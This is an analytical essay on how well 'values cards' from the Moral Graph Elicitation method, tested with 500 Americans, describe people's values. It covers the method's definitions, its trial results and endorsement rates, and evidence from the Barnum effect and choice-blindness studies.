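# How well validated are values defined as attention within particular choices?

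## What is a value when it is defined by what a person attends to in a choice?

A newer approach to describing human values treats a value as a set of things that a person looks for when making a particular kind of choice. For example, a man who values honesty might, while talking, watch for phrases that his listener could take the wrong way. Describing his value means describing what he watches for. By contrast, psychologists mostly use questionnaires that score every respondent on the same list of values, and public consultations tend to collect statements that people can vote for.

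Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), all of the Meaning Alignment Institute, set out the approach in full in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They wanted to help companies that train language models identify which human values the models should respect. An earlier public consultation had produced agreement on comments such as "The AI should be fun", which they thought too vague to guide a model. They proposed Moral Graph Elicitation instead, in which a chatbot interviews people about their values, a language model turns each interview into a short text, and participants then judge which of two values is wiser in a given context. The researchers tried the procedure with 500 Americans.

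Every later step in the procedure depends on those short texts, so if they misdescribe the people interviewed, the judgments of wisdom compare the wrong things. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) places attention-based values in a wider family called thick models of value, which take a stance on what can count as a value and how values are structured. The paper lists several drawbacks of this family, including that it is "still mostly theoretical".

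### Criteria, attention and living well

Klingefjord and colleagues start by defining values as criteria used in choice that are not merely instrumental, a definition they credit to the philosopher Charles Taylor. In their example, you are choosing a restaurant where you can reconnect with a dear friend. You look for a place that is open and that affords the intimacy you value in your friendships. Both criteria affect your choice, but they count only the intimacy as a value, because whether the restaurant is open has no bearing on anything you want to "uphold, honor, or cherish".

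Klingefjord and colleagues then use theories of sequential choice to connect criteria to attention. In these theories, a person makes a decision through a series of smaller ones, testing each option against some criterion and keeping or dropping it before going on to the next. If this is right, the path of a person's attention through the options reflects their criteria, and an interviewer can ask about that attention. Klingefjord and colleagues call a criterion that a person pays attention to when making a choice an *attentional policy*. "Open" and "affords intimacy" are both examples.

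Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, gave another reason to look at attention. Economists often infer what people want from the option they choose, and call this a revealed preference. Edelman's counterexample is a man who makes a witty remark to his colleagues. When he speaks, he chooses that remark over silence and over his second-best joke. But he had these jokes to choose from because he had earlier started looking for witty things to say. A record of his final choice leaves out that search, and Edelman thinks we learn more about the man from the search.

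An attentional policy counts as a value only if it is *constitutive*, meaning that the person regards it as part of living well and not merely as a means to something else. Edelman's draft illustrates the distinction with three cases. A driver watches the road to avoid crashing. An employee speaks carefully because her boss fires people who don't. A third person decides to be more honest with friends, then finds that the friendships feel closer and the friends are unexpectedly helpful. All three policies bring benefits, but the driver and the employee follow theirs for the expected effects and would happily stop if the danger went away. The third person has concluded that honesty is part of the kind of friendship he wants, and he treats the benefits as evidence for that conclusion.

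Klingefjord and colleagues concede in a footnote that the distinction between instrumental and intrinsic is a bit vague, and they leave its defence to others. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Edelman described the range between the two as "a bit of a spectrum". That matters for measurement because the filter gives only a yes or a no. For example, a diner might look for a quiet restaurant so that she can hear her friend, which makes quiet a means, but quiet may also be part of how she wants to spend an evening with someone she loves. Two careful interviewers could classify that criterion differently without either making a mistake.

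In the final version of the definition, a *value* is a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in a shared context of choice. A *values card* (or "card") is the written form, with a title, a summary of a line or two, and a list of the policies. The list is the important part. In a short talk on the method, *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, the speaker told the audience to ignore the title and summary, which the software generates.

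Honesty shows why the authors want this much detail. They present three cards that a person might sum up with that one word:

- Epistemic Humility belongs to someone who attends to doubts that arise from the limits of her methods, and to the clarity that comes from keeping facts apart from speculation.
- A person with Honest Exchange looks for precise phrasings, for details that do justice to a topic, and for openings in which the other person can share what he knows.
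- Embodied Authenticity directs attention inward, to sensations of openness or constriction that tell the speaker whether she fully endorses what she is saying.

All three people might give the same answer to a questionnaire item about the importance of honesty, but they would behave differently in the same conversation. The first would add a caveat about the evidence, the second would ask a question, and the third might say something risky because it felt true.

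Edelman also excludes from the definition what he calls social visions (how a family or a nation ought to be), political causes, and the standards people hold one another to. Klingefjord and colleagues likewise treat "Abortion is Murder" as an ideological statement that may or may not have a value behind it. Researchers may define the term this way, but a card could then describe a woman's attention accurately and still omit what she would have named first if a friend had asked for her values.

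This definition draws on philosophical theories of choice. As Klingefjord and colleagues present him, Taylor holds that people use their values as a language for evaluating options, so that one option stands out as noble and another as mundane. They take an account of how values fit together from Ruth Chang. When honesty and tact conflict, a person may find a more comprehensive value that shows when each should come first. Taylor's later work supplies another relation, in which a new value corrects an error or omission in an old one and the person counts the change as learning. Moral Graph Elicitation uses these two relations to define "wiser". Value A is wiser than value B in a context if someone who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B there. Klingefjord and colleagues add that Chang and Isaac Levi have shown how preferences could follow mathematically from a set of such criteria.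 This work supports the view that values could have the form of a card, but it is not evidence that a chatbot can find out which card belongs to whom.

### From a slogan to a card

The interviewer in the trial was a chatbot built on the language model GPT-4. Participants could choose one of three contentious scenarios to open the interview: a Christian girl considering an abortion who asks what she should do, a parent whose ten-year-old son refuses to do his homework, or a user who wants to know what weapons the January 6th rioters used. Participants then said what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.

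This opening question is already somewhat removed from what the interview is supposed to measure. A woman may want a machine to consider different things when it advises strangers than she considers in her own decisions. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem among their limitations: the best values for a language model in some contexts may not be the best for a human.

Most people answer such a question with goals, rules or slogans. The chatbot has four strategies for getting them to describe what they attend to instead.

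The chatbot usually begins with similar choices, and asks what the participant pays attention to when she chooses by the value she has started to describe. If she has offered a rule or a slogan, the chatbot can ask what good thing it is there to enable, and what she looks at when she decides that it is right. If she still can't answer, the chatbot asks when she has lived by this value or one like it, and what she attended to then. If no story comes to mind, it asks her to think of someone she admires for embodying the value, and to say what that person would pay attention to.

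The four strategies yield different kinds of evidence. A story about a particular decision at least concerns the participant's own attention, though she may misremember it, while an answer about a role model is a guess about what someone else attends to. That answer may reveal an ideal she sincerely holds, but the definition requires criteria that she herself uses in choosing. The finished card doesn't show which strategy produced it.

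Once the chatbot has a set of attentional policies, it has instructions to check that they are constitutive. The 2024 paper describes this step in a single sentence, but Edelman's earlier draft explains how a human interviewer might do it. The interviewer asks why the policy is wise in its context, and notes whether the answer gives one goal, such as keeping a job, or diffuse benefits that the person has only begun to discover. She then asks whether he would drop the policy, and be glad to have his attention free, if those reasons no longer held. She can also ask whether he would let a clone of himself do the attending. Someone who watches the road only to stay alive should gladly let the clone do it, whereas someone who regards honesty as part of friendship would want to keep attending to it himself. Finally, she asks whether he also monitors the result while following the policy. Edelman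 reports that the answers "almost always coincide", but he gives no counts. He also wrote that he was not proposing these interviews for collecting data at scale.

The software then uses a separate prompt to draft the card from the policies. Before showing the participant the draft, it searches for an existing card that seems to express the same value. If it finds one, it shows her that canonical card instead. She can keep editing until she is satisfied.

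Klingefjord and colleagues print one complete interview, in which the steps look less tidy in use. The participant had chosen the abortion scenario. She opened by saying that life is sacred, that the baby has a soul and that abortion would be murder. When the chatbot asked for a personal story, she answered with a commandment. It asked again, and she recalled that in college, when she was already a Christian, she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. Asked what she attended to when looking back, she mentioned how others would feel, how frightened she had been, and her failure to consider the full outcome of her actions. She then mentioned the Bible as a guide. The chatbot asked whether consulting it made her feel more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values, and she agreed in almost the same words.

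The resulting card was titled Religious Adherence. Its summary was an instruction that ChatGPT should help the user adhere to their religious beliefs. Its list included "feelings of loyalty and blessing", although the participant mentioned neither loyalty nor blessing in her messages. The list omitted the feelings of other people, which she had mentioned. None of the chatbot's questions resembles the clone test. If anything, the question about confidence invited her to name a benefit.

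She said that the card was exactly right as long as the user was a Christian, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot explained that the card concerned only her personal values, but she said she was not satisfied. When it narrowed the question to her own conversations with ChatGPT, she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value, and the transcript ends without a revised card. Part of the problem is that the card served both as a description of what guides her and as a rule for how a machine should treat other people. It may have been fair as a description, but she was objecting to it as a rule.

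This is one interview out of hundreds, and the authors picked it because her opening message received the highest prompt-based rating for ideology of all the replies to the abortion question. It shows that the format allows a card to add or drop something, but we can't use it to estimate how often either happens.

Before the trial, Meaning Alignment Institute, which built the method, worried in *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* that the chatbot could "lead the witness" and leave people with cards that don't represent their true position. It also raised the possibility that the process favours people who are good at introspection. The institute's *Our Tech* page says the chatbot double-checks that it isn't "incepting" values in people's minds, but describes no test of whether this works. Edelman and colleagues later warned that, after a long dialogue with a language model, it is hard to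 distinguish what users would have reported themselves from suggestions they simply accepted. They aimed the warning at methods that record values as free text, but it seems to apply just as well to an interview in which a language model proposes the wording.

### How a card differs from a questionnaire score

A value inventory, such as the questionnaires of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, scores everyone on the same list of values, which the researcher chooses in advance. A card's content comes from the conversation, applies to one kind of choice, and includes no numerical score. Cards can therefore capture distinctions like the one between Epistemic Humility and Honest Exchange, which an inventory can capture only if the researcher anticipated them. But there is no obvious way to run many routine checks on cards. A researcher can correlate a person's inventory scores from March with her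 scores from June, but to compare two cards, someone must first judge whether two different lists of phrases describe the same value. Cards also do not record how much a value matters to a person relative to her other values, which inventories are designed to estimate.

### Reliability and validity

The usual standards for judging a measurement still apply. *Reliability* is how closely the results agree when someone repeats the measurement with another rater, on another day or with another version. *Validity* is how well evidence supports the claim that the results measure what they are meant to measure.

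A measurement can be repeatable without measuring what it is meant to measure. Suppose an interviewing chatbot produces a card about religious adherence whenever a participant mentions the Bible, whatever else she says. A devout woman who mentions it in two interviews a month apart would get that card both times, and two readers of the transcripts would agree about which value the chatbot found. The procedure is highly repeatable, but it detects mentions of the Bible. Some of the people who mention it may attend to how frightened the other person looks when they face a hard choice.

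A little algebra shows why repetition can't expose this kind of fault. For simplicity, treat the outcome of an interview as a number $X$ and split it into three parts:

$$X = V + B + E$$

Here $V$ is the thing we want to know, $B$ is a bias that returns each time the same person gives an interview, and $E$ is noise that changes from one occasion to the next. If the noise is independent of the rest, reliability is the share of the differences between people that would come back on repetition:

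$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V+B)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

$V$ and $B$ enter this ratio together, so a procedure that consistently recorded only bias would score close to 1. To separate $V$ from $B$, a researcher needs information from outside the interview, such as what the person looks at or later chooses.

Low reliability limits how valid a measure can be. If $X$ is mostly noise, it can't track anything well, and under the same assumptions its correlation with any other quantity can't exceed the square root of its reliability. A measure with a reliability of 0.49 could correlate with people's actual choices at 0.7 at most. Cards aren't numbers, so researchers would have to use rates of agreement, corrected for chance matches, but the same reasoning applies. Cards would have to be reliable to be very valid, though reliability wouldn't guarantee validity.

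### What a card commits its readers to

Suppose an interview with a schoolteacher produces a card titled "Honest Exchange". Anyone who takes the card as a record of her value accepts five claims about her, each of which could be false.

1. She attends to these things. In the relevant conversations she really does notice phrasings that might mislead and openings in which the other person could speak. This is a claim about her mind at the time of choosing, and she could sincerely get it wrong. Edelman suggests asking for recent occasions: someone with a policy of vulnerability should be able to list opportunities for it that she has lately considered, including some that she let pass.

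2. They matter to her for their own sake. She would go on looking for precise phrasings even if imprecise ones never got her into trouble with parents or the head teacher.

3. They belong to this context. Edelman, who says that he values vulnerability, doesn't attempt it with his father or when he gives directions to a stranger, and he expects anyone who has a policy to know where it stops. The claim has a consequence for repeated interviews. A second conversation about the same kind of choice should lead back to the same value, barring a change of heart, while one about a different choice need not.

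4. Another person with the same card shares her value. The Institute's early description treated two values as identical if they would lead to the same choices in the same situation. Klingefjord and colleagues ask for more, including that people who followed either card would attend to exactly the same things. The two standards can come apart, since a colleague might arrive at the same careful sentence because he was worried about the evidence for it.

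5. The card guides her choices. Someone who has read it should be able to say something about what she will do, and should do better than someone who knows only her age, her politics and her general opinion of honesty.

Either claim can be true without the other. The employee with the strict boss attends closely to her phrasing, so only the first claim is true of her. The second can be true without the first when a father sincerely believes that patience is part of being a good parent but, on most evenings, never thinks of it.

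Edelman illustrates the last claim with an example that looks beyond the choice itself. Janet takes a miserable job and explains that it was the only way to feed her children, and also that she believes in taking responsibility for her family. Her acceptance of the job fits either motive, so Edelman proposes looking at the other options she considered. She should have considered a wider range if she was looking for ways to take responsibility than if she was looking for any job that would feed her family. A researcher with a record of her search could check this prediction. Edelman grants, however, that information about constitutive policies requires more introspection and articulacy than information about preferences, and is "much harder to verify".

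Klingefjord and colleagues also argue that values in this format are "somewhat more difficult to fabricate" than slogans. They reason that people learn what to attend to by living by a value, so a rousing speech or pressure from friends can supply the word "honesty" but can't easily supply the list of things to attend to. They limit the argument to well-meaning participants who repeat an ideology, and leave malicious ones to other defences. The argument has some merit, since someone who has never sat with a dying relative would probably struggle to say, unprompted, what a good companion notices in that room. But in the interview a language model drafts the list, and it can write a convincing one for a value that nobody in the conversation has ever lived by. The participant only has to recognise the description as a good one, which people can do for many values that they admire but don't practise.

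## What did the trial with 500 Americans measure?

In 2023 Klingefjord and colleagues built a web application for Moral Graph Elicitation and paid 500 Americans to go through it. This trial is still the main source of evidence about values cards. It mostly tested whether ordinary people could complete the procedure and whether their answers would combine into something that could guide a language model. Most of its results have little bearing on whether the cards accurately describe the people interviewed.

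### The sample and the interview

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The sample matched the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. The researchers don't report matching it by religion, which probably matters because one scenario begins "I am a Christian girl". Participants also chose their own scenario, so those who discussed abortion were self-selected. We therefore can't use the trial to estimate how common a value is among Americans.

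After the interview with GPT-4, participants looked at some other people's cards, judged three short stories about people whose values had changed, and answered a survey. The whole process took a median of 15 minutes, so a typical interview must have been shorter.

In the trial, 97% of participants ended up with a card. This is evidence that the process is usable, since many of them began with a slogan or a rule. But the chatbot had instructions to keep asking questions until it could confidently write a card, and a language model can write a plausible card from very little information, so we would expect a high completion rate whether the cards were accurate or fluent guesses. The researchers also seem to count the woman in their published transcript as a success, although she objected to how her card would apply to other people.

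After the software merged cards it classified as expressing the same value, 85 values remained, an average of between five and six people per value. A stricter or looser standard for merging would have left a different number of values.

For comparison, the researchers ran two consultations, with 300 participants each, on pol.is, a platform where people submit short comments and vote on one another's. One repeated an earlier consultation about rules for a chatbot, and the other used the abortion question. They then compared participants' survey ratings of the processes. They report no second measure of anyone's values, such as a questionnaire, to check the cards against.

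### How votes on stories became edges

The procedure produces a *moral graph*, a network of the cards in which an arrow, or edge, from one card to another means that participants judged the second value wiser in some context.

GPT-4 did much of the work of proposing moves from one value to a wiser one. It grouped cards that could plausibly be more and less wise versions of each other. For each pair, it named something meaningful that both values were really about, explained what the move to the second value clarified, and described how the items on the first card would change. It then turned this reasoning into a story.

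In the published example, the narrator used to think that discipline was the key to success, but pushing himself through routines left him exhausted. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy led him to read for hours, and he realised that curiosity could drive his growth better than force. Participants read this story alongside two cards, Inspiring Discipline and Igniting Curiosity, and said whether the narrator had become wiser. The software picked each participant's three stories for their similarity to that participant's own card.

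In the 2024 paper, an edge requires a majority of voters to agree that one value is wiser in the given context, and the final graph has 100 edges. An earlier account, Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, published in October 2023, sets out a stricter rule. Voters had four options: the change made the person wiser, it made the person less wise, the two values were unrelated or parallel concerns, or the voter was unsure. The researchers dropped an edge if a substantial minority thought that it should point the other way. They also dropped it if the answers had high entropy, which measures how widely votes spread over the options:

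$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of voters who chose option $i$. Entropy is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 2 if the votes split evenly four ways.

In this earlier count, 71 potential edges had enough votes to consider, and the researchers eliminated only 2 because people disagreed about the direction. That would leave 69 edges rather than 100. In the 2024 paper, the researchers mention three answers (yes, no and not sure) rather than the four in the earlier account, and they don't explain why the number of edges grew. They may have collected more votes or relaxed the rule. The figure of 2 in 71 applies only to the earlier count. For the graph with 100 edges, the researchers say they left out unresolved conflicts about 4% of the time.

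Disagreement was low on both counts, but participants judged only a small, selected set of value pairs. With three stories each, 500 participants could cast at most 1,500 votes, or an average of 15 for each of the 100 edges. The 85 cards form 3,570 possible pairs, so the edges cover less than 3% of them. GPT-4 chose these pairs because one value could plausibly improve on the other, then wrote a story in which it did.

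Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. One test could be to show other participants an equally polished story with the same two values in the opposite order, perhaps about someone who drifts between enthusiasms until he discovers discipline. If most readers thought that this narrator had become wiser too, the votes would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than the values. The researchers report no such comparison.

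Even without this problem, the votes wouldn't show that the cards describe participants accurately. If a database error had attached every card to the wrong participant after the interviews, voters could still have read the cards and stories and agreed just as strongly that curiosity was wiser than discipline. We could learn something about what Americans admire from their agreement, but every card would misdescribe the person named on it.

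One result comes closer to linking the cards with people's lives. The researchers used a prompt to find 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. These conversations produced 20 different values. The most common, Informed Autonomy, appeared in 22% of the conversations, or about 13. The researchers treated it as an "expert" value and tracked its position as votes came in. It rose when they ranked cards by PageRank, an algorithm that ranks a card highly if other highly ranked cards point to it, and fell slightly when they counted direct votes.

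If cards reflect what people have learned from experience, women who have faced this decision should produce different cards from people who haven't. But the researchers don't report how often everyone else who chose the abortion scenario produced Informed Autonomy. If that rate was also about 22%, the value was simply popular, whereas a rate of 5% would be modest evidence that the cards track a relevant difference between people. The researchers presumably have the data to check this.

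### Do the cards belong to contexts?

The trial also tested whether cards from one scenario would suit another. Participants saw six cards, drawn from the scenario they had chosen and the other two, and selected those they thought it would be wise to apply in their own scenario. Klingefjord and colleagues reasoned that if the cards didn't generalise, people would select only those from their own scenario.

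Instead, participants selected cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the times they saw one, and cards from other scenarios 38.3% of the time.

The researchers read this as evidence that the cards generalise, which they want because language models will face situations that nobody has asked participants about. But they also argue that values are "highly contextual", and their definition links each value to a shared context of choice. If a card from a conversation about homework suits the abortion question as well as a card from a conversation about abortion, it's hard to see what the context contributed. This result could also mean that the cards are vague enough to seem reasonable almost anywhere.

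Klingefjord and colleagues could reply that a scenario isn't the same as a context. They define a scenario as the user's whole question and a context as a short description of one aspect of it, such as "When advising someone in distress". A frightened girl and a desperate parent may both be in distress, so a value that belongs to that context should apply to both. This seems to follow from their definitions, but participants judged whether cards suited the scenario as a whole, so the test can't support the claim about contexts either.

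The way the software chose the six cards weakens both readings. It took the 12 cards with the most votes per showing and the 12 newest, ranked them by similarity to the participant's own card, and displayed the top six. Someone whose card was about helping a girl think for herself might therefore have seen a parenting card about letting a child find his own reasons, but probably not one about enforcing rules. The result is evidence of generality only for cards that already resembled what the participant had said about her own scenario. It is also weak evidence against contexts, since the cards most likely to look out of place rarely appeared.

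Participants selected 38% of the cards, or a little over two of the six on average, so they were telling the cards apart on some basis other than the scenario of origin. The tie is also less exact than it looks from the decimals. If we assume that all 500 people saw six cards, three of them from their own scenario, and that each selection was independent, the result is compatible with a true difference of up to three percentage points in either direction.

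A better test would show people cards chosen at random, including some from very different choices, such as where to take an old friend for dinner. If people selected those cards as often as the others, the cards would be too vague to belong to any context. If they selected cards less often as the choices became less alike, that would give some support to the claim that cards belong to particular contexts.

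### Advice for a machine

The interview opened by asking what ChatGPT should consider, so a woman who picked the abortion scenario could describe at least three different things. She could say what she attended to when she faced such a decision herself, perhaps mostly her parents and her degree. She could say what she would attend to if a frightened friend asked her for advice, such as signs that the friend had already made up her mind. Or she could say what she thinks a machine should attend to when a stranger asks it, and she might want it just to give accurate information and suggest someone to talk to.

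The chatbot's follow-up questions about personal experience bring the conversation back to the participant's own choices, but the finished cards are instructions for ChatGPT. The card Igniting Curiosity mixes the two. Its summary is an instruction to spark genuine curiosity in the user, and its list includes moments when the user's eyes light up with interest. A parent or teacher can watch for that, but a chatbot that receives typed messages can't. We can't tell from the card alone whether the phrase preserves something a participant notices in children or whether GPT-4 supplied it because it sounded right.

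Klingefjord and colleagues say the interview asked participants which values they would themselves use in responding. The limitation they acknowledge is that these values could be a poor guide for a machine, for example because the ideal role for an AI system in therapy may differ from a human therapist's. Another limitation is that participants could propose values that would guide a machine well but don't describe the participants themselves accurately.

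There is some reason to expect the two to differ. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) cite studies in which people sometimes judged humans and AI systems differently. They argue that this challenges the assumption that AI systems should do what humans would do in the same situation. Those studies didn't use values cards, so they are only indirect evidence. A direct test would be to ask half the participants what they would attend to if a friend asked them the same question, and compare their cards with the other half's.

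Asking people about the model may be the right choice for training it. The Meaning Alignment Institute also thought it made agreement easier, since people who disagree about the ideal response can often agree on what the model should take into account. The institute reported that Republicans and Democrats agreed on values for ChatGPT despite their different views on abortion. But the more that agreement depends on asking about ChatGPT, the less we can infer from it about the values Republicans and Democrats use in their own lives.

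### What happened to the larger trial?

In October 2023 the institute planned to extend the graph from 3 cases to 100, with participants from around the world, and estimated that recruitment and computing would cost $50,000. It then planned to train an existing model further on the result, or fine-tune it, and test whether people preferred it. In the 2024 paper, the researchers wrote that they were already fine-tuning a model on "a new, larger moral graph" and would soon know whether users liked the model.

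The plan for the larger graph seems to have changed. The Meaning Alignment Institute's list of research projects calls it a "large-scale synthetic moral graph", which suggests that a language model would generate the values. In *Wise AI*, a grant proposal on the funding site Manifund, Klingefjord likewise planned to generate synthetic data and have crowd workers evaluate the resulting model. He expected to produce an open model, a dataset and an academic paper within four to six months. In his final report on the grant, he says that other sources funded the project, and he gives no results.

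The Meaning Alignment Institute released a model, WiseLLaMa-8B, in December 2024. To build it, the researchers collected questions from users and asked a strong language model what it would be wise to attend to in each situation. After a check that these considerations were constitutive, they generated responses based on them and used these to fine-tune a small open model from Meta. They then recruited 78 crowd workers to evaluate its answers to new questions. The workers found the answers more interesting and novel, but the researchers called their findings "by no means conclusive evidence" that the approach gives a model integrity, by which they mean acting consistently on clear values. The model has no accompanying paper, according to its documentation (Meaning Alignment Institute, *WiseLLama-8B*).

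This experiment doesn't measure whether cards describe people accurately, because the considerations didn't come from interviews. If anything, it shows that a language model can fill in the format without a participant, which is a reason to look for evidence that participants' answers shape their cards.

Edelman and colleagues returned to the method in 2025 in *Full-Stack Alignment*, but their evidence still comes from the original trial. They list as an open question whether the procedure can capture values across larger and more diverse populations. No title in the Meaning Alignment Institute's newsletter up to February 2026 announces a second round of interviews. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a second trial of the procedure with human participants or independently replicated the first.

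The table lists five kinds of evidence that would help show whether a card accurately describes someone's value, and whether the 2023 trial collected each kind.

| Kind of evidence | Question it addresses | 2023 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Do participants say that the card expresses what they care about? | Measured |
| Agreement between readers | Do independent readers find the same value in the same interview? | Not measured |
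| Re-elicitation | Does a second interview about the same kind of choice produce the same value? | Not measured |
| Attention | Do people attend to the things on their card when they choose? | Not measured |
| Prediction | Does the card help to predict what the person will choose? | Not measured |

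## Does a participant's endorsement show that the card is right?

The researchers in the 2023 trial checked whether the cards fitted participants by asking them. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented, 95% felt well represented by a merged card, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position in the moral graph. These percentages come from different questions, not all of which were about the card.

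### What did participants agree to?

According to the paper's abstract, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process. This figure probably comes from a survey question that participants answered afterwards on a scale from 1 to 5: "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" The researchers counted a 4 or a 5 as agreement. But the question covers both the participant's own card, which she submitted, and other people's values, which she voted for. A participant who found her own card slightly off but liked the values she voted for could reasonably have answered 4.

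The researchers later asked participants about merged cards, the existing cards that the software had shown them in place of their own drafts, and 95% felt that theirs represented them well. This result bears more directly on whether the card is right, because it concerns the card alone. However, the researchers don't report how they worded the question or how many people answered it.

About 485 participants finished with a card, and 85 cards remained after merging. If each of the 85 began as one participant's draft, then around 400 people, or more than four in five, ended up with a card that the software had written from somebody else's interview. Nearly all of them were happy with it, assuming that the 95% covers them. The software may have been good at finding people who shared a value, or people may be easily satisfied with the card they are given.

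Participants saw their own value next to two neighbours, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% agreed that their value was in a fair position in the graph. In an appendix to the same paper, the researchers write that they asked people with a "less wise" value whether they endorsed the winning value ahead of their own, and that in 89% of cases they did. For details they refer back to the section on fair positions, which describes no such question. A participant can think that her value was placed fairly and still prefer it to the winner. So the appendix probably overstates the fairness result, unless the researchers asked both questions and happened to get the same percentage twice.

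The researchers also surveyed the two groups of 300 people who had used pol.is, and Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every question the researchers considered relevant. But nobody had interviewed the pol.is groups or written a description of them. The group that discussed abortion started from 25 comments that the researchers had taken from people's opening replies in the main trial, before the chatbot's follow-up questions. So the survey compares people who voted on strangers' first reactions with people who spent a quarter of an hour on a process that began with their own views. It's reasonable evidence about which process people prefer. The researchers present it as evidence of legitimacy, for which approval matters in its own right. To learn about accuracy, we would want a comparison group who had the same interview and then received the wrong card.

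### How much can agreement tell us?

The argument from endorsement to accuracy is roughly that a participant knows what she cares about, at least well enough to recognise a description of it. She reads the card and compares it with what she knows, and if the two didn't match, she would say so. On this argument, her endorsement shows that the card is right.

We can put a number on how much this argument depends on people speaking up. Suppose, for simplicity, that every card is either right or wrong. Let $r$ be the share of cards that are right, $a$ the share of people with a right card who endorse it, and $b$ the share of people with a wrong card who endorse it anyway. The overall rate of endorsement is

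$$e = ra + (1-r)b$$

and so

$$r = \frac{e-b}{a-b}$$

In the trial, $e$ was about 0.89. If we assume that 95% of people with a right card endorse it, the share of right cards depends on $b$ as follows.

| Share of wrong cards that people endorse anyway | Share of cards that are right |
|---|---|
| 20% | 92% |
| 50% | 87% |
| 80% | 60% |
| 85% | 40% |
| 89% | 0% |

If people accepted half of all wrong cards, the survey result would still imply that nearly nine in ten cards were right. If they accepted 80% of wrong cards, many cards could be wrong, and at 89% every card could be. The trial doesn't estimate $b$, the share of wrong cards that people accept.

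The same problem affects a result that Klingefjord and colleagues offer as evidence of robustness. They reasoned that strongly ideological people might feel that the chatbot was trying to convert them to another cause. To test this, they had a language model score each participant's first reply from 1 to 5 for how ideological it was, sorted the replies into three groups, and compared the groups' average answers to the survey question. They found no correlation between how ideological the replies were and how participants answered.

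This does count against the worry about conversion. It's much weaker evidence that the chatbot described ideological people as accurately as everyone else, because so many answers were near the top of the scale (a ceiling effect). Suppose 20% of the least ideological participants and 40% of the most ideological got a wrong card. If people endorse 95% of right cards and 80% of wrong ones, then 92% of the least ideological group would endorse their cards, against 89% of the most ideological. The most ideological group's error rate is twice as high, but its endorsement rate is only three percentage points lower, which would be easy to miss in a comparison of averages.

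### Would people notice a wrong card?

Psychologists have long known that people accept descriptions of themselves too easily. In a classroom demonstration published in 1949, Bertram Forer gave 39 of his students a personality test, and a week later he handed each of them a personality sketch that he said came from their answers. They all got the same sketch. Forer had taken most of it from an astrology book, and it consisted of remarks that fit nearly everyone, such as that the reader wants other people's admiration and tends to be self-critical. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students rated its accuracy at about 4.3 on average.

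Psychologists now call this the Barnum effect. In later experiments, people tended to rate the same text as more accurate if they believed someone had written it specifically for them. They also tended to rate flattering texts as more accurate than unflattering ones.

A participant in the trial had good reason to think that her card was about her, since it appeared at the end of a conversation about her own views. The card was also almost bound to be flattering, because the chatbot looks for things a person would be proud to live by. The cards vary more in how general they are. Of the three that Klingefjord and colleagues use to illustrate honesty, Epistemic Humility includes the sense of purpose that comes from refining one's beliefs in light of counter-evidence, which few people would disown. Embodied Authenticity includes moments when words resonate in the speaker's body, which many people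 would find alien. We should therefore expect the Barnum effect to inflate endorsement more for cards like Epistemic Humility than for cards like Embodied Authenticity.

Forer wrote his sketch without using anything his students had told him, whereas a card starts from a conversation in which someone has often talked about her own life. That gives us reason to expect more of the cards to be right, but it doesn't suggest that people are good at spotting the wrong ones.

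Klingefjord and colleagues believe that further tweaks to the method could raise the endorsement rate from 95% to 99%. They might do this by matching people to better cards or by making the cards vaguer and more flattering, and nobody could tell from the endorsement rate which had happened.

Some of the agreement may also come from acquiescence, the tendency to say yes to a question whatever its content. The researchers paid the participants, and agreement is always the favourable answer in the survey results they describe. The Meaning Alignment Institute reported that Republicans endorsed the values they had submitted and voted for even more strongly than Democrats did, and were more likely to say that they trusted the process and that it had clarified their thinking. We would see this pattern if Republicans in the sample simply said yes more readily. But Democrats reported the larger gain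 in respect for other participants, which doesn't fit that explanation.

Participants also didn't approve of every card they saw. When the researchers showed them six cards chosen for being similar to their own, they picked only 38% as wise to apply in their scenario. This suggests that they were reading the cards, although judging a card wise isn't the same as saying it describes you. Survey designers usually deal with acquiescence by wording some questions so that yes is the unfavourable answer. The researchers could have done this by asking whether the card left out anything important.

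Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested whether people notice when someone gives them a false account of their own moral views, which is closer to the situation of a person reading her card. They asked 160 volunteers in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. About half rated abstract principles, and the others rated statements about current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email on a large scale to combat crime and terrorism.

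The researchers then asked each volunteer to turn back to the first page, read three of the answers aloud and explain them. By then a hidden slip of paper had come away from the page, and two of the three statements now had the opposite meaning, but the ratings were unchanged. Someone who had firmly agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email appeared to have firmly agreed that they should be permitted to.

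Volunteers accepted a little over half of these reversals, and 69% of volunteers accepted at least one. Three raters read the volunteers' explanations without knowing their original answers, and found that 53% of volunteers had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once. Volunteers were more likely to catch a reversal the more strongly they had agreed or disagreed, but even when they had marked 1 or 9, they missed 31.4% of the reversals. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at catching reversals than the rest.

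If we take "a little over half" as an estimate of $b$, the formula implies that about 86% of the cards in the trial were right. But a reversal is an extreme error, and most errors in a card are likely to be subtler, such as a neighbouring value or an added phrase that the participant never used. People probably let those errors pass more often than they let a reversal pass. On the other hand, volunteers in the park saw their own pen mark beside the statement, which gave them a strong reason to think it was their answer. The chatbot presents the card as an attempt and invites changes, so participants should have felt freer to object. It's hard to say which of these differences matters more.

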